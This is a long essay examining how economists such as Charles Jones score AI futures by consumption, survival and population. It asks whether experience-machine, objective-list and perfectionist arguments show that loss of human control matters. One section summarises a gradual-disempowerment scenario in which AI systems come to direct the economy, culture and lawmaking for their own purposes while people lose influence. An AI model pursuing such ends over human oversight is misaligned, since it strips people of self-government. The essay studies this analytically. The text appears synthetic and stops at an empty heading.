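# The experience machine, objective-list theories and perfectionism as objections to scoring AI futures by consumption

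## How a consumption-based model scores a future

Economists who study artificial intelligence sometimes have to rank very different futures, such as one where growth speeds up several times over, one where it continues at its old pace, and one where everybody dies. They do this with a welfare function, a formula that turns a description of a future into one number. In work on AI, that description usually covers how much each person consumes, whether people survive and how many of them there are. A score computed from only these three things is a consumption-based score.

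Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it, as distinct from how just or admirable the life is. On several theories of well-being, a person can become worse off while consuming as much and living as long as before, for instance by losing any say over her own affairs. The best-known argument here is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user whatever experiences he likes. Other arguments come from objective-list theories, which tie well-being to particular goods, and perfectionism, which ties it to the exercise of human capacities. If any of these arguments is sound, two AI futures with equal scores may differ greatly in how good they are for the people in them.

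### Jones's welfare function

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones asked when society should continue developing AI, and when it should stop, if the technology brings both very fast growth and some chance of killing everyone. To answer, he needed to measure wealth and extinction on the same scale.

The scale starts from flow utility, written u(c): the value the model gives to one person living one year at consumption level c. Jones sets the value of being dead at zero. He could have put the zero anywhere, but having put it there he needs a year of life to come out positive, since otherwise the model would rank dying above living. He then adds up flow utility over everyone alive and over all future years, and gives later years less weight through a discount rate, ρ. If N people each consume a constant amount c for ever, the sum has a simple form:

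U = N ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c) dt = N · u(c) / ρ

With N and ρ fixed, futures rank in order of u(c). If extinction is possible, Jones multiplies U by the probability that humanity survives, because futures in which it goes extinct add nothing. A fuller version lets consumption grow and lets births and deaths change the population, but it still scores a future by the discounted sum of the flow utilities of everyone alive.

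In *Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured past growth in welfare across countries, including the number of people. They estimate that since 1960, one per cent more people has added about as much welfare as nearly three per cent more consumption per person.

For u(c) itself Jones uses a form that is standard in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), if γ is any other number

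The parameter γ sets how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to flow utility, about 0.69. When γ is 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c, and each doubling halves the remaining distance to ū, which flow utility can never exceed however much people consume. For γ above 1, the term added to ū is negative, so without ū every year of life would score below zero and death would be preferable.

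### Putting numbers in

The size of ū has to come from evidence about how much people value staying alive. Economists measure this with the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death. Much of the evidence comes from the extra pay for dangerous jobs. Jones uses a figure of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with perhaps 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

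In the model, that ratio is v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c). Dividing by u′(c), the value of one more unit of consumption, converts utility into units of consumption, and dividing by c expresses the result in years of consumption. If today's consumption is set at 1, then u′(1) is 1 for any γ, so v(1) equals u(1) and flow utility today must be 6. With log utility, log 1 is zero, so ū is 6. With γ = 2, u(1) is ū − 1, so ū is 7.

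Feeding higher levels of consumption into the two formulas gives these values for a year of life:

| Consumption per person (today = 1) | Log utility (γ = 1, ū = 6) | γ = 2, ū = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.9 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 7 |

American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and the United States is now about 50 times richer than the least developed countries. A further 55-fold rise would increase flow utility from 6 to 10 under log utility, but only to 6.98 under γ = 2, where no further growth in consumption could add more than another 0.02.

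Jones then applies the score to a gamble in which AI makes consumption grow 10% a year for as long as people use it, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". One more year of use brings a gain worth 10% of consumption and a 1% chance of losing a future worth v(c) years of consumption. Continuing raises the expected score until v(c) reaches 10.

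Under log utility, flow utility v(c) is 6 + log c, which rises from 6 to 10 when consumption grows about 55-fold. At 10% growth a year that takes 40 years, and with a 1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%. A planner with log utility would accept this one-in-three risk of human extinction, because a 67% chance of a flow utility of 10 has an expected value of 6.7, compared with a certain 6 without the technology.

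This result is sensitive to the yearly risk and to γ. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping point falls to a v(c) of 5, which people today have already passed, so the planner never starts. If the risk stays at 1% but γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, having raised consumption by 57% at a total risk of 4%.

Jones also considers an AI that delivers unlimited consumption at once, in exchange for a single one-time risk. With γ = 2, this would raise u(c) from 6 to 7, so a planner who compared it with staying at 6 for ever would accept a risk of at most one in seven. But consumption would have grown at 2% a year without AI, and with Jones's discount and mortality rates, accounting for that growth halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. If the fast-growth version of AI also halves the death rate, the largest acceptable risk with γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%, because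 the ceiling on u(c) does not limit the value of extra years of life. For a population that is already rich, then, a score with γ at 2 or more depends almost entirely on whether people are alive and for how long.

Jones wants to find out which assumptions drive the answer to whether we should stop AI, not to give a verdict. Even so, his model clearly leaves out human control. His introduction mentions the worry that humans "could be left behind or even annihilated", but the model has a term only for annihilation.

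### Later changes to the welfare function

Jones has returned to the subject several times and mostly kept u(c) unchanged. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses the same formula with the curvature fixed at 2, and each year of life still gets its value from consumption alone. Instead of summing over people, it models one representative person who cares only about her own remaining life. An optional term adds the welfare of future generations, but Jones sets it to zero in the main case. Even so, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios he tries.

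Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), which appears in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* according to Conversable Economist (2026), is mostly about how fast growth will come. He discussed life after work on a Stanford podcast, in an interview published by McDowell (2026), saying that in economic models work is "a bad, not a good" and that a world of abundance and leisure would be a good one. He added that his own work gives him meaning and that he expects people to find it elsewhere, in learning, friends, music and sport. He raises power over AI when he discusses catastrophe, repeating the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question of how people can retain power forever over entities more powerful than they are. His slides for the same material also put the question under existential risk, so in this treatment keeping control matters because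 losing it might get people killed.

A larger change comes in a paper that Jones wrote with Philip Trammell, also an economist at Stanford. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, let flow utility depend on the date as well as on what people buy, so that it can take in new goods, better quality and things that no market sells. Their slides name freedom among these things. They do not try to write such a function down. They infer its movement from the value of a statistical life, which is high either because life is good or because a dollar has come to mean little. The second effect can be estimated from interest rates, and taking it out leaves a formula for growth in lifetime utility:

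growth in lifetime utility = growth in the value of a statistical life + ρ − i

where i is the interest rate. On this measure lifetime utility in the United States has risen more than fivefold since 1940. Passing the growth of consumption through a fixed u(c) gives only about a doubling. The estimate is delicate: with an interest rate four percentage points above the Treasury-bill rate, the same method shows lifetime utility falling by more than half.

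In principle, this approach can account for control. If people lost their freedom and came to value their lives less, they would pay less to avoid dying, and the measure would fall. In practice, it works on the past, where wages and prices can be observed, and it combines the value of freedom with that of antibiotics and better television, with no separate price for losing control. It would also be hard to apply in a future where machines do the work, since dangerous jobs, and the pay premium for them, would disappear. u(c) is still the usual tool for scoring futures.

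### Two futures with equal consumption

Two hypothetical futures have the same population, consumption per person and lifespan. In the self-governing world, people direct their own lives and institutions. People in the dependent world live in comfort but have lost control, which here covers personal autonomy, a causal role in what happens, and collective self-government.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed picture of how the dependent world might come about. It describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state by small steps, without any AI system seizing power. Institutions serve people fairly well today, the paper argues, because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will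 carry out orders. If AI takes over those jobs, institutions will no longer need people, and deliberate steering will lose most of its force. The paper compares the result to oil states, which can live off oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild version, which they call relative disempowerment, from an absolute version in which people struggle to feed themselves. The dependent world is the mild version. Labour's share of national income gradually falls towards zero, but people live well on returns from capital, redistribution or a basic income. Growth is fast but increasingly serves the purposes of AI systems, and people have little say in where resources go. AI systems make most of the stories, news and lessons, still for human audiences, and act as colleagues, advisers, therapists and romantic partners. Crime and petty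 corruption fall and public services improve. Elections go on, and politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing laws mean. Citizens cannot follow the reasoning behind decisions. Protest achieves nothing because the state no longer depends on citizens' cooperation and can stop protests before they start.

In this picture, people lose some kinds of control more than others. Collective self-government is almost gone, and so is most people's causal role in the economy. Personal autonomy is weaker because AI systems filter what people read and hear, but people could presumably still choose their friends, their hobbies and where to live. Kulveit and colleagues write that the economic outcome would mean "an enormous loss of human potential", even if the quality of life never fell below today's. But they describe the cultural outcome as "not obviously bad in and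 of itself" and worry mainly about where it leads.

They also doubt that the comfort would last, and think the process could plausibly end in extinction. Accounting for that possibility takes no new theory of value, because hunger and death already lower a consumption-based score. The case in which the comfort lasts is harder for the score. The likelihood of either version is disputed, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms behind such scenarios, but the comparison between the two worlds does not depend on how likely they are.

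Suppose that consumption in both worlds is 55 times today's. A year of life then scores 10 in both under log utility and 6.98 in both with γ = 2. Population, life span and discount rate are also the same, so the total scores are equal. A planner who goes by the score would take the same one-in-three risk of extinction to reach either world. She would give up no consumption to move from the dependent world to the self-governing one, and she would prefer the dependent world if it were one per cent richer.

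### What u(c) stands in for

Whether that planner is making a mistake depends on what well-being consists in. Four kinds of theory matter for the question.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes, pleasure for the better and pain for the worse. It is one of the mental-state theories, which hold that only a person's experiences can make her life go better or worse.

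On a preference-satisfaction theory, also called desire satisfactionism, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The thing she wants has to come about, but she need not feel anything when it does. A mother who wants her son to be safe has what she wants if he is safe, even if she gets no news of him.

According to objective-list theories, several things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Defenders disagree about what belongs on the list, and control over one's own life is one candidate.

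Perfectionism is the view that a good life consists in developing and exercising the capacities central to human nature, such as reasoning and choosing. Perfectionists and objective-list theorists often recommend the same things, but perfectionists have one explanation for why all of them are good.

The function u(c) in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024) gives the value of a year at a given level of consumption. It doesn't explain why the year has that value, so it isn't itself a theory of well-being. Hedonists can use it because money buys pleasure and relief from pain. It suits preference-satisfaction theories because the $10 million figure comes from what people choose when they trade money against danger. Defenders of objective lists and perfectionists can point out that richer people tend to have more schooling, better health and more time for the things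 these theories count as good. Each of them can accept u(c) as a stand-in, as long as consumption is correlated with whatever they think matters.

That condition may fail in the dependent world. Jones's value of 6 for a year of life comes from Americans who vote, work and mostly run their own lives. The 6 already includes whatever those activities add to the worth of a year, along with food, housing and medicine, and the calibration doesn't show how much of it they account for. A modeller who uses the same ū for the dependent world assumes that losing control takes nothing away from the 6. The share lost on a given theory is that theory's control discount, λ. In Jones's formula λ is fixed at zero, because c is the only term that can vary from one future to another.

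## Nozick's experience machine and the experiments on it

A hedonist would set the control discount at zero for any loss of control that leaves people feeling as good as before. Defenders of other mental-state theories would do the same if people's experiences didn't change. Nozick aimed his experience machine at all of these theories, and for several decades most philosophers thought the argument decisive. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, listed 28 authors who had treated it as a refutation. Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher who defends hedonism, told the New Statesman (2025), "Then along comes Nozick and apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish." Lorenzo Buscicchi's survey of the debate in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Experience Machine*, dates the end of this consensus to about 2010, when philosophers began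 running experiments.

### The machine in 1974 and in 1989

In "The Experience Machine", a short section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she is actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She chooses her experiences two years at a time from a library that companies have compiled by studying other people's lives. After two years she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years of experiences. While she is in the tank, she doesn't know she is there.

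Nozick asks whether the reader would plug in, and he tries to remove some reasons for refusing that have nothing to do with how good the life would be. Other people can plug in too, so the reader doesn't have to stay outside to look after them. He also tells the reader not to worry about who will service the machines, or let a few moments of distress beforehand outweigh a lifetime of bliss.

He expects readers to refuse all the same, and gives three reasons. People want to do certain things, and in some cases they want the experience of doing them only because they want to do them. They also want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has spent years in the tank is no longer any sort of person, whether brave or cowardly, kind or unkind, so Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine limits its user to a world made by human beings, while many people want to stay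 open to contact with something deeper. Nozick also imagines a machine that would turn the user into whatever sort of person he wanted to be, and a "result machine" that would produce in the world any result the user would have produced, but he thinks both would still leave something out.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick retold the story with stricter conditions. The choice is now for the rest of one's life. The user forgets having made it, so knowing that nothing is real can't spoil her pleasure, and she can set a random device to keep some uncertainty in her days. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines to everyone. Nozick is asking only about value, so he sets aside whether we could know that we are not already plugged in and whether the machine's world is a real world of its own. He can accept that somebody facing a life of torture might well be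 better off plugging in, because a hedonist has to make the stronger claim that life in the machine would be the best life or tie for best.

Nozick also supports his answer with a case that doesn't involve a machine. A parent's child will have a very satisfying life, but only because of deceptions she will never detect. The critics and friends who praise her work snicker behind her back, her partner has secret affairs, and her children detest her. Nozick thinks few parents would call her life wonderful just because it feels wonderful to her. She enjoys being admired because she believes the admiration is real, and she wants it to be real, not just to enjoy believing that it is.

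The move from two years to a lifetime also removes one reason a hedonist could accept for refusing. When Weijers asked a group of students about the 1974 machine, 9% of those who refused said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing. They may well have been right, but their answer doesn't show whether reality matters.

### From refusing to refuting

The simplest way to get an argument out of the machine starts from what people prefer. Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Wellbeing*, set it out in three steps in order to attack it:

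1. People would not give up their commitments for a life in the machine, even though the machine would bring them better mental states.
2. So people value more than their own mental states.
3. So there is more to people's well-being than their mental states.

The problem is the step from 2 to 3. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades gets something he values, but we would naturally say he sacrificed his own well-being for it. A stamp collector may value the stamps for their own sake, yet benefit from the collection only through the pleasure and patience it brings. A mental-state theorist can therefore grant that people value many things for their own sake, and add that these things affect a person's well-being only through that person's mental states, if at all. Buscicchi makes a similar point about money. Most people want to be rich, but it doesn't follow that anyone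 who doesn't is making a mistake.

Nozick himself rejected the argument from preferences. In 1989 he wrote that connection with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that its importance is the reason we desire it. (He wanted the machine to count against preference-satisfaction theories as well as hedonism.) Put that way, the argument is an inference to the best explanation: people's reactions are evidence, and the value of reality is what accounts for them. Buscicchi gives a version of it, and Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, number the premises in much the same way:

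1. Told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer real life to life in the machine.
2. The best explanation of this preference is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people for its own sake is that it is good for them in itself.
4. If contact with reality is good for people in itself, every mental-state theory is false.

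This argument is stronger because it allows that people sometimes want things that do them no good. It requires only that the value of reality best explains their preference in this case. A better explanation would therefore defeat it. Experiments can help test both premises. They might show that people don't refuse the machine, which would refute premise 1, or that people refuse for some reason other than caring about reality, which would refute premise 2.

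Premise 3 is harder to test. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, writes that she would refuse the machine because she wants to know what happens to the people she loves, and would want to know whether or not it was good for her. If most refusals are like hers, reality matters to people, but premise 3 may still be false. To separate such refusals from self-interested ones, we would need to know which desires concern a person's own good. That takes a theory of well-being, which is what the argument was supposed to settle.

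### Why people refuse

Most people refuse the original machine. In August 2012 Weijers surveyed four classes of first-year students, two in marketing and two in philosophy, giving each student one scenario. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 13 (16%) said they would plug in. Hindriks and Douven (2018), who used a shorter text, found that 29% were willing to plug in.

By Weijers's count, 34% of the students who refused gave a reason that Nozick's story rules out, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction. Another 10% called the machine scary or unnatural, and he took this to mean that they had imagined something worse than Nozick described. Buscicchi objects to discounting this second group, since the artificiality of the machine's world is one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out. Excluding both groups, about 37 of the remaining 50 students refuse, which is 74% instead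 of 84%, so failure to accept the story as told can account for only a small part of the refusal.

In a 2018 study, Löhr put several versions of the machine to philosophers and lay people, and the philosophers were only slightly more consistent from one version to the next. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers had imagined the case wrongly in some way, compared with 39% of the lay people. One philosopher could not ignore a husband and son, and another said that a girlfriend would be sad. Löhr's result does not undermine the refusal itself, but it weakens the inference for anyone who rests it on philosophers' trained judgement, because that judgement appears to be about as noisy as everybody else's.

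A more damaging idea, which Kawall had already suggested in 1999, is that people refuse because they don't want to leave the life they have. Suppose somebody offers you an extremely happy and productive life that would also make other people happier, on condition that you leave your home, family and friends forever. Most people would turn down this offer, even though it involves no machine.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed Nozick's scenario. He told undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been plugged into an experience machine by mistake, that their whole life so far had been a program, and that they could now unplug. He gave each of three versions to 24 students. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46% preferred to stay in the machine, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. When real life meant a maximum-security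 prison, 87% stayed. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% stayed.

The Monaco result is awkward for Nozick because the life in Monaco was real and presumably at least as pleasant, yet half the students still preferred the life they knew. De Brigard attributes both this result and the refusal of Nozick's machine to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still defends this explanation and adds risk aversion as another.

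De Brigard's study weakens the inference drawn from people's refusal of Nozick's machine, though by less than some summaries suggest. Buscicchi reports only that the share choosing reality fell to 13%, but that figure comes from the prison version, which mainly shows that people dislike prison. The other figures are rough because there were only 24 students in a group, and the true share behind the 46% could easily lie anywhere between 28% and 65%. De Brigard did not ask the same students Nozick's own question, and he did not remove status quo bias, since in his version the machine is the status quo. Hawkins adds that the machine life De Brigard described was an ordinary mixture of good and bad, so the study did not test whether the best possible machine life would be the best life.

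Weijers tried to design a version with no status quo. A stranger, Boris, has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and the question is what would be best for Boris himself. Of the people Weijers asked, 54.5% chose the machine. (Accounts of the sample differ. One of Weijers's notes gives 77 respondents and a later article gives 82, but only 77 fits the percentage, which would then be 42 people.)

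Weijers reached this version in steps, and his conference slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), compare the effect of each. Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12 points, and giving the stranger a half-and-half past added another 12. All three differences were statistically significant. A good part of the original refusal therefore depends on how the story is told, which weakens both the claim that people refuse and the inference from it. Weijers concluded only that his version gives no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories.

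In an earlier round of these surveys, in 2011, Weijers told respondents that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 (60%) chose the machine for Boris. In the 2012 version, people in the machine only felt as if they made autonomous decisions, and the share fell to 54.5%. One would expect a fall if people care about really making their own decisions, but with samples of this size a gap of six points is well within chance.

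Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Weijers made the machine life far more pleasant than the real one. Someone who thinks that pleasure and contact with reality are both good for people, but that a lot of pleasure is worth more than contact with reality, would also send Boris to the machine, as they would a person whose real life was lonely and full of pain. This view also fits De Brigard's results, in which many more students chose to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. About 45% of Weijers's respondents chose the real life for Boris even though it was far less pleasant, which a hedonist has to explain as a mistake.

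Another interpretation is that people are attached to their present lives for good reasons. Basil Smith ran a version of the reversed machine in 2011 with a more varied group than De Brigard's students, and suggested that his respondents were holding on to particular things of value, above all the people they knew. Weijers later tested the importance of relationships on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He offered 140 Americans a cleaned-up machine in which they would meet only simulated people, and 42% said that accepting would be best for them. He then asked another 101 the same question, but added that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, so they would never see them again either way. In this group, 68% said that accepting would be best for them.

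These figures come from conference slides, which don't go through a journal's review, but the first one weakens Nozick's argument. If 42% accept, a majority refuses, but not the "vast majority" that the argument needs. The jump to 68% is harder to interpret. Life outside is less real in one sense once everyone you love has left it, because much of the reality people care about consists of other people. It is also less pleasant, so a hedonist would predict the jump too. In a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) took the result to show that people matter more to us than reality does. He left open whether wanting to keep one's relationships is a bias, since that may depend on whether the relationships have to be real or only have to feel as if they continue. Smith's explanation would show that people aren't being irrational, but not that contact with reality is good for them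 in itself.

When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences, the share of people accepting rose from 29% to 53%. Buscicchi thinks the two cases are too different to compare, and he has a point. A person who takes the pill still sees the world as it is, meets real people and does real things. Her feelings may no longer fit her situation, but she hasn't lost contact with it. The increase is therefore weak evidence that people refused the machine because they disliked the electrodes and tank, and it does little to undermine the inference drawn from their refusal.

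The most recent experiment Buscicchi describes, by Inglis in 2021, is the only one of them about a whole future. Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine a world in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives constant pleasure, like a heroin high, but no virtual world. Only 5.3% agreed that this was a good future that we should desire to achieve. Like the comparison between the self-governing world and the dependent world, the question is about everybody at once. But a future can be bad for reasons other than how well people's lives go for them, and participants may have found this one shameful, boring or a waste. The result therefore neither weakens nor supports the inference from refusing the machine to a conclusion about well-being.

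### Two lives that feel the same

All these surveys ask what somebody would or should choose. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, argues that Nozick's argument doesn't depend on choices. On his reading it has two premises: plugging in would not be best for a person, and hedonism implies that it would be. Nozick asks what we would choose only to help us see that the first premise is true. Nozick could therefore grant that fear or habit explains why people refuse, as long as they also judge that the machine would not be best for them. Bramble admits, though, that the same fear or habit might be distorting this judgement.

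In a 2006 article, Roger Crisp tested the judgement with less interference by comparing two whole lives. In the first, a person lives a rich and pleasant life that she chooses for herself, writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. The second feels exactly the same but takes place in an experience machine. Hawkins retells the comparison with twins. Molly has a wonderful life, while Polly is put at birth into a machine that gives her the same experiences moment for moment. Both die content at a hundred. A hedonist has to say that the two lives were equally good for the twins. Anyone who thinks Molly had the better life has rejected every mental-state theory.

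Nobody in this story makes a choice, so status quo bias should have little effect on the reader's judgment. Polly doesn't give up friends or a home, and the reader doesn't have to trust that a machine won't break down, because both lives are over. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, argues that philosophers should use the machine only to ask directly how good two experientially identical lives are. He thinks this gives some reason to reject hedonism, but not a decisive one.

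The philosopher Shelly Kagan had used the same structure in 1994 without a machine. One businessman dies happy, loved by his family and respected by his colleagues and community. Another has exactly the same experiences, but his family and colleagues are deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think the second man had the worse life, and technophobia can't explain that reaction. His case is also closer to ordinary life than Polly's, since he has a real job and a real house and is wrong only about what other people feel for him.

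Cosker-Rowland tested an equal-pleasure case on 81 people from Mechanical Turk, using Boris again. Half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine and half in reality, and he would be just as happy and live just as long whichever he chose. For him, 73 people (90%) chose reality and 8 chose the machine. Of those 8, 7 had either ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

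The survey had no box for people who thought the two lives equally good, which is the answer a hedonist would give. Buscicchi thinks this mistake undermines the study. Cosker-Rowland's partial defence is that everybody had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, while most wrote that reality matters in itself. Cosker-Rowland also argues that people who saw no difference would have split about evenly between the two boxes. This is less convincing, because someone who saw no difference would still have a reason to tick the box for reality.

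Weijers and Nicholls call this reason the freebie problem. Nobody should be completely certain that hedonism is true. Suppose a woman is 99% sure of it. For her, contact with reality has a 1% chance of being good in itself, and a life with equal pleasure gives her that chance for nothing. In symbols, let h be the value of the pleasure in either life, q the probability that reality is good in itself, and r how much it would then be worth:

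machine life = h

real life = h + q · r

Real life is the better choice for any q above zero, so almost everyone in a survey could choose reality while being nearly certain that hedonism is true. In Nozick's original case the machine offers extra pleasure, d, and a person who wants to do best for herself should stay out only if q · r is greater than d. Refusing then means giving up the extra pleasure, so a refusal shows that the person takes reality seriously.

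This objection works well against Cosker-Rowland's survey, where people had to pick one of two lives for Boris, but much less well against Crisp and Lin's argument. Anyone would accept a free lottery ticket, but if asked whether it was a winning ticket, they would say it almost certainly wasn't. The question about Molly and Polly also calls for a judgment rather than a choice. A reader who was 99% sure of hedonism would say that the twins' lives were almost certainly equal, whereas most people who hear the story have the impression that Molly's was better, which isn't a hedge against uncertainty about hedonism.

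Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise a different worry in a 2014 book. They suspect that when one life is morally better than another, we mistake this for its being better for the person who lives it. Molly, for example, writes a novel that people read and makes discoveries that people use, while Polly does nothing for anyone. Molly's life is morally better than Polly's, but it may not be better for Molly. The point is fair for scientists and novelists. Cosker-Rowland's vignette told people to ignore the effects on others and say what was best for Boris himself, but people can't always set a moral judgement aside when asked to.

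The deceived businessman is a better test. He can run the same company, pay the same wages and be as good a father as a man whose family really loves him, so the difference between them can't come from what they contribute to the world. The people around him are still behaving badly, and anger at them might affect our view of his life. We can remove this moral difference by supposing that they pretend out of kindness. The sense that he is missing something then gets weaker, but it doesn't seem to go away, because he wanted his wife to love him and she doesn't. None of these surveys separated the moral judgement from the judgement about well-being, so this part of the case relies on reflection alone. The objection probably explains some of the difference people see between Molly and Polly, but there is no good reason to think it explains all of it.

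A hedonist can still deny that Molly's life was better and complain that the argument assumes its conclusion. Lin replies that the premises of any valid argument can all be true only if its conclusion is true. An argument may also give a good reason for its conclusion without persuading people already committed against it.

The identical-lives cases hold pleasure equal, so they can show at most that losing contact with reality makes a life worse, perhaps only slightly. Measuring how much worse requires trading reality against pleasure, and those are the cases most distorted by status quo bias and by respondents ignoring the scenario's rules. Weijers's Boris case is the least affected of them. Respondents divided nearly evenly over it, which suggests that a typical respondent valued contact with reality about as much as the extra pleasure on offer. But Weijers described the machine life only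 as "vastly more enjoyable", which can't be converted into a percentage. Hawkins notes that Nozick never worked out the size of the loss either.

The comparison also does not settle what Polly lacks. Hawkins supposes that both twins want to visit Japan. Molly goes, while Polly only has Japan-like experiences. One explanation of why this is worse for Polly is that what she wanted did not happen. Another is that she has false beliefs about her own life, and it is good for a person to know the truth about it. These explanations lead to different conclusions if something Polly wants does happen and she never finds out. Her life has then gone better on a preference-satisfaction theory, but not on a theory that values only knowledge. Someone who thinks that Molly had the better life can adopt either a preference-satisfaction theory or an objective-list theory that includes knowledge. Philosophers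 have often overlooked the second option and gone straight from the machine to preference-satisfaction theories.

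## Why comfort without control differs from the machine

People in the dependent world, unlike those in the experience machine, eat real food, live in real houses and have real friends, and a woman who wants to see Japan goes to Japan. Readers who think that Molly's life went better than Polly's are reacting to the fact that Polly's friends, novel and discoveries never existed. The dependent world involves no such illusion, so someone could reject every mental-state theory because of the twins and still think that the dependent world is as good for its people as the self-governing one.

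People in the dependent world might still have some illusions. Elections go on there, and voters who believed that their votes still settled anything would be mistaken, much as Kagan's businessman is mistaken about his family. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* describes a private version of this mistake, in which a person weighs several options and picks the best without knowing that it is the only one open to her. When she finds out, she judges that her choice lacked something, even though she would have picked the same option if the others had been open. Telling people the truth would end such illusions but would not restore their control. So suppose that people in the dependent world know exactly how it works.

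### The transformation machine and the result machine

Nozick's less famous machines come closer to this world. He designed each to supply something the previous one lacked. The experience machine gives its user no character of her own, so the transformation machine turns her into whatever sort of person she would like to be, provided she remains herself. She could make herself brave and witty and then plug into the experience machine. Nozick is sure that nobody would, and concludes that something matters besides experiences and character. Perhaps people want to make a difference in the world, so the result machine produces in the world any result its user would have produced. In joint activities, it adds her "vector input", meaning the size and direction of the contribution she would have made. In 1989 he also imagined a machine that gives everyone a matching piece of the same illusion,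 so that nobody is alone in it. He found this less objectionable, but still objected to it.

A University of Notre Dame teaching page on Nozick combines three of the machines. A person becomes a gifted doctor in the transformation machine, the result machine produces a cure for the common cold, and the experience machine gives her the experience of discovering it. Would she find as much value in this as in training as a doctor and finding the cure herself? (The page takes the result machine to deliver whatever the user dreams of achieving. On Nozick's wording it delivers only what she would have achieved awake, which for most people does not include a cure for the common cold.)

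De Lazari-Radek and Singer suspected that Molly's life seems better for her than Polly's does for Polly only because Molly did more for other people. The result machine also helps test this suspicion. With it, Polly's novel reaches readers and other scientists use her discoveries, so the world benefits equally from both sisters. If Molly's life still seems better, her usefulness to others can't be the reason.

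Nozick's own complaint doesn't depend on illusion either. What disturbs him most about these machines is "their living of our lives for us". He suggests that people want to live (an active verb, he points out) in contact with reality. In 1989 he added that this contact includes exploring the world, altering it and creating something new in it, and that people want to choose freely, not merely seem to. He is asking for activity as well as reality, and a world can provide one without the other.

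In the best version of a dependent world, AI systems pass the laws that citizens would have passed, build the schools they would have built and find the cures that their scientists would have found. This world is a result machine, but nobody is in a tank. Wall describes one person's life under such an arrangement, using a distinction he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. She has few significant options but leads the life she wants. She gets each thing because she would have chosen it if she had been able to, yet she has no control over whether she gets it. On Wall's account, she lacks control over her life even though it largely fits what she values. The dependent world that Kulveit and colleagues describe is worse, since growth there increasingly serves the purposes of AI systems and outcomes would often differ from what people would have brought about.

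*Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (2020) also takes the machine out of the tank. It proposes an "Experience Machine n.0", a built environment that shapes the lives open to everyone in it, including future generations. Its worst case is a world of fully predictable and programmable people who "perform rather than live their lives". They would still be human beings, but they would have lost much of what matters about being human. That is a judgement about the value of humanity, and it could be true even if the lives went well for the people living them. People in the dependent world are also a long way from fully programmable.

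There is much less evidence that activity matters than that reality does. Nozick reports a reaction to the result machine but declines to elaborate on it. Experiments on the experience machine mostly concern illusion. The closest they come to testing whether activity matters is Weijers's change of wording about autonomous decisions, which made no clear difference.

### Three kinds of control

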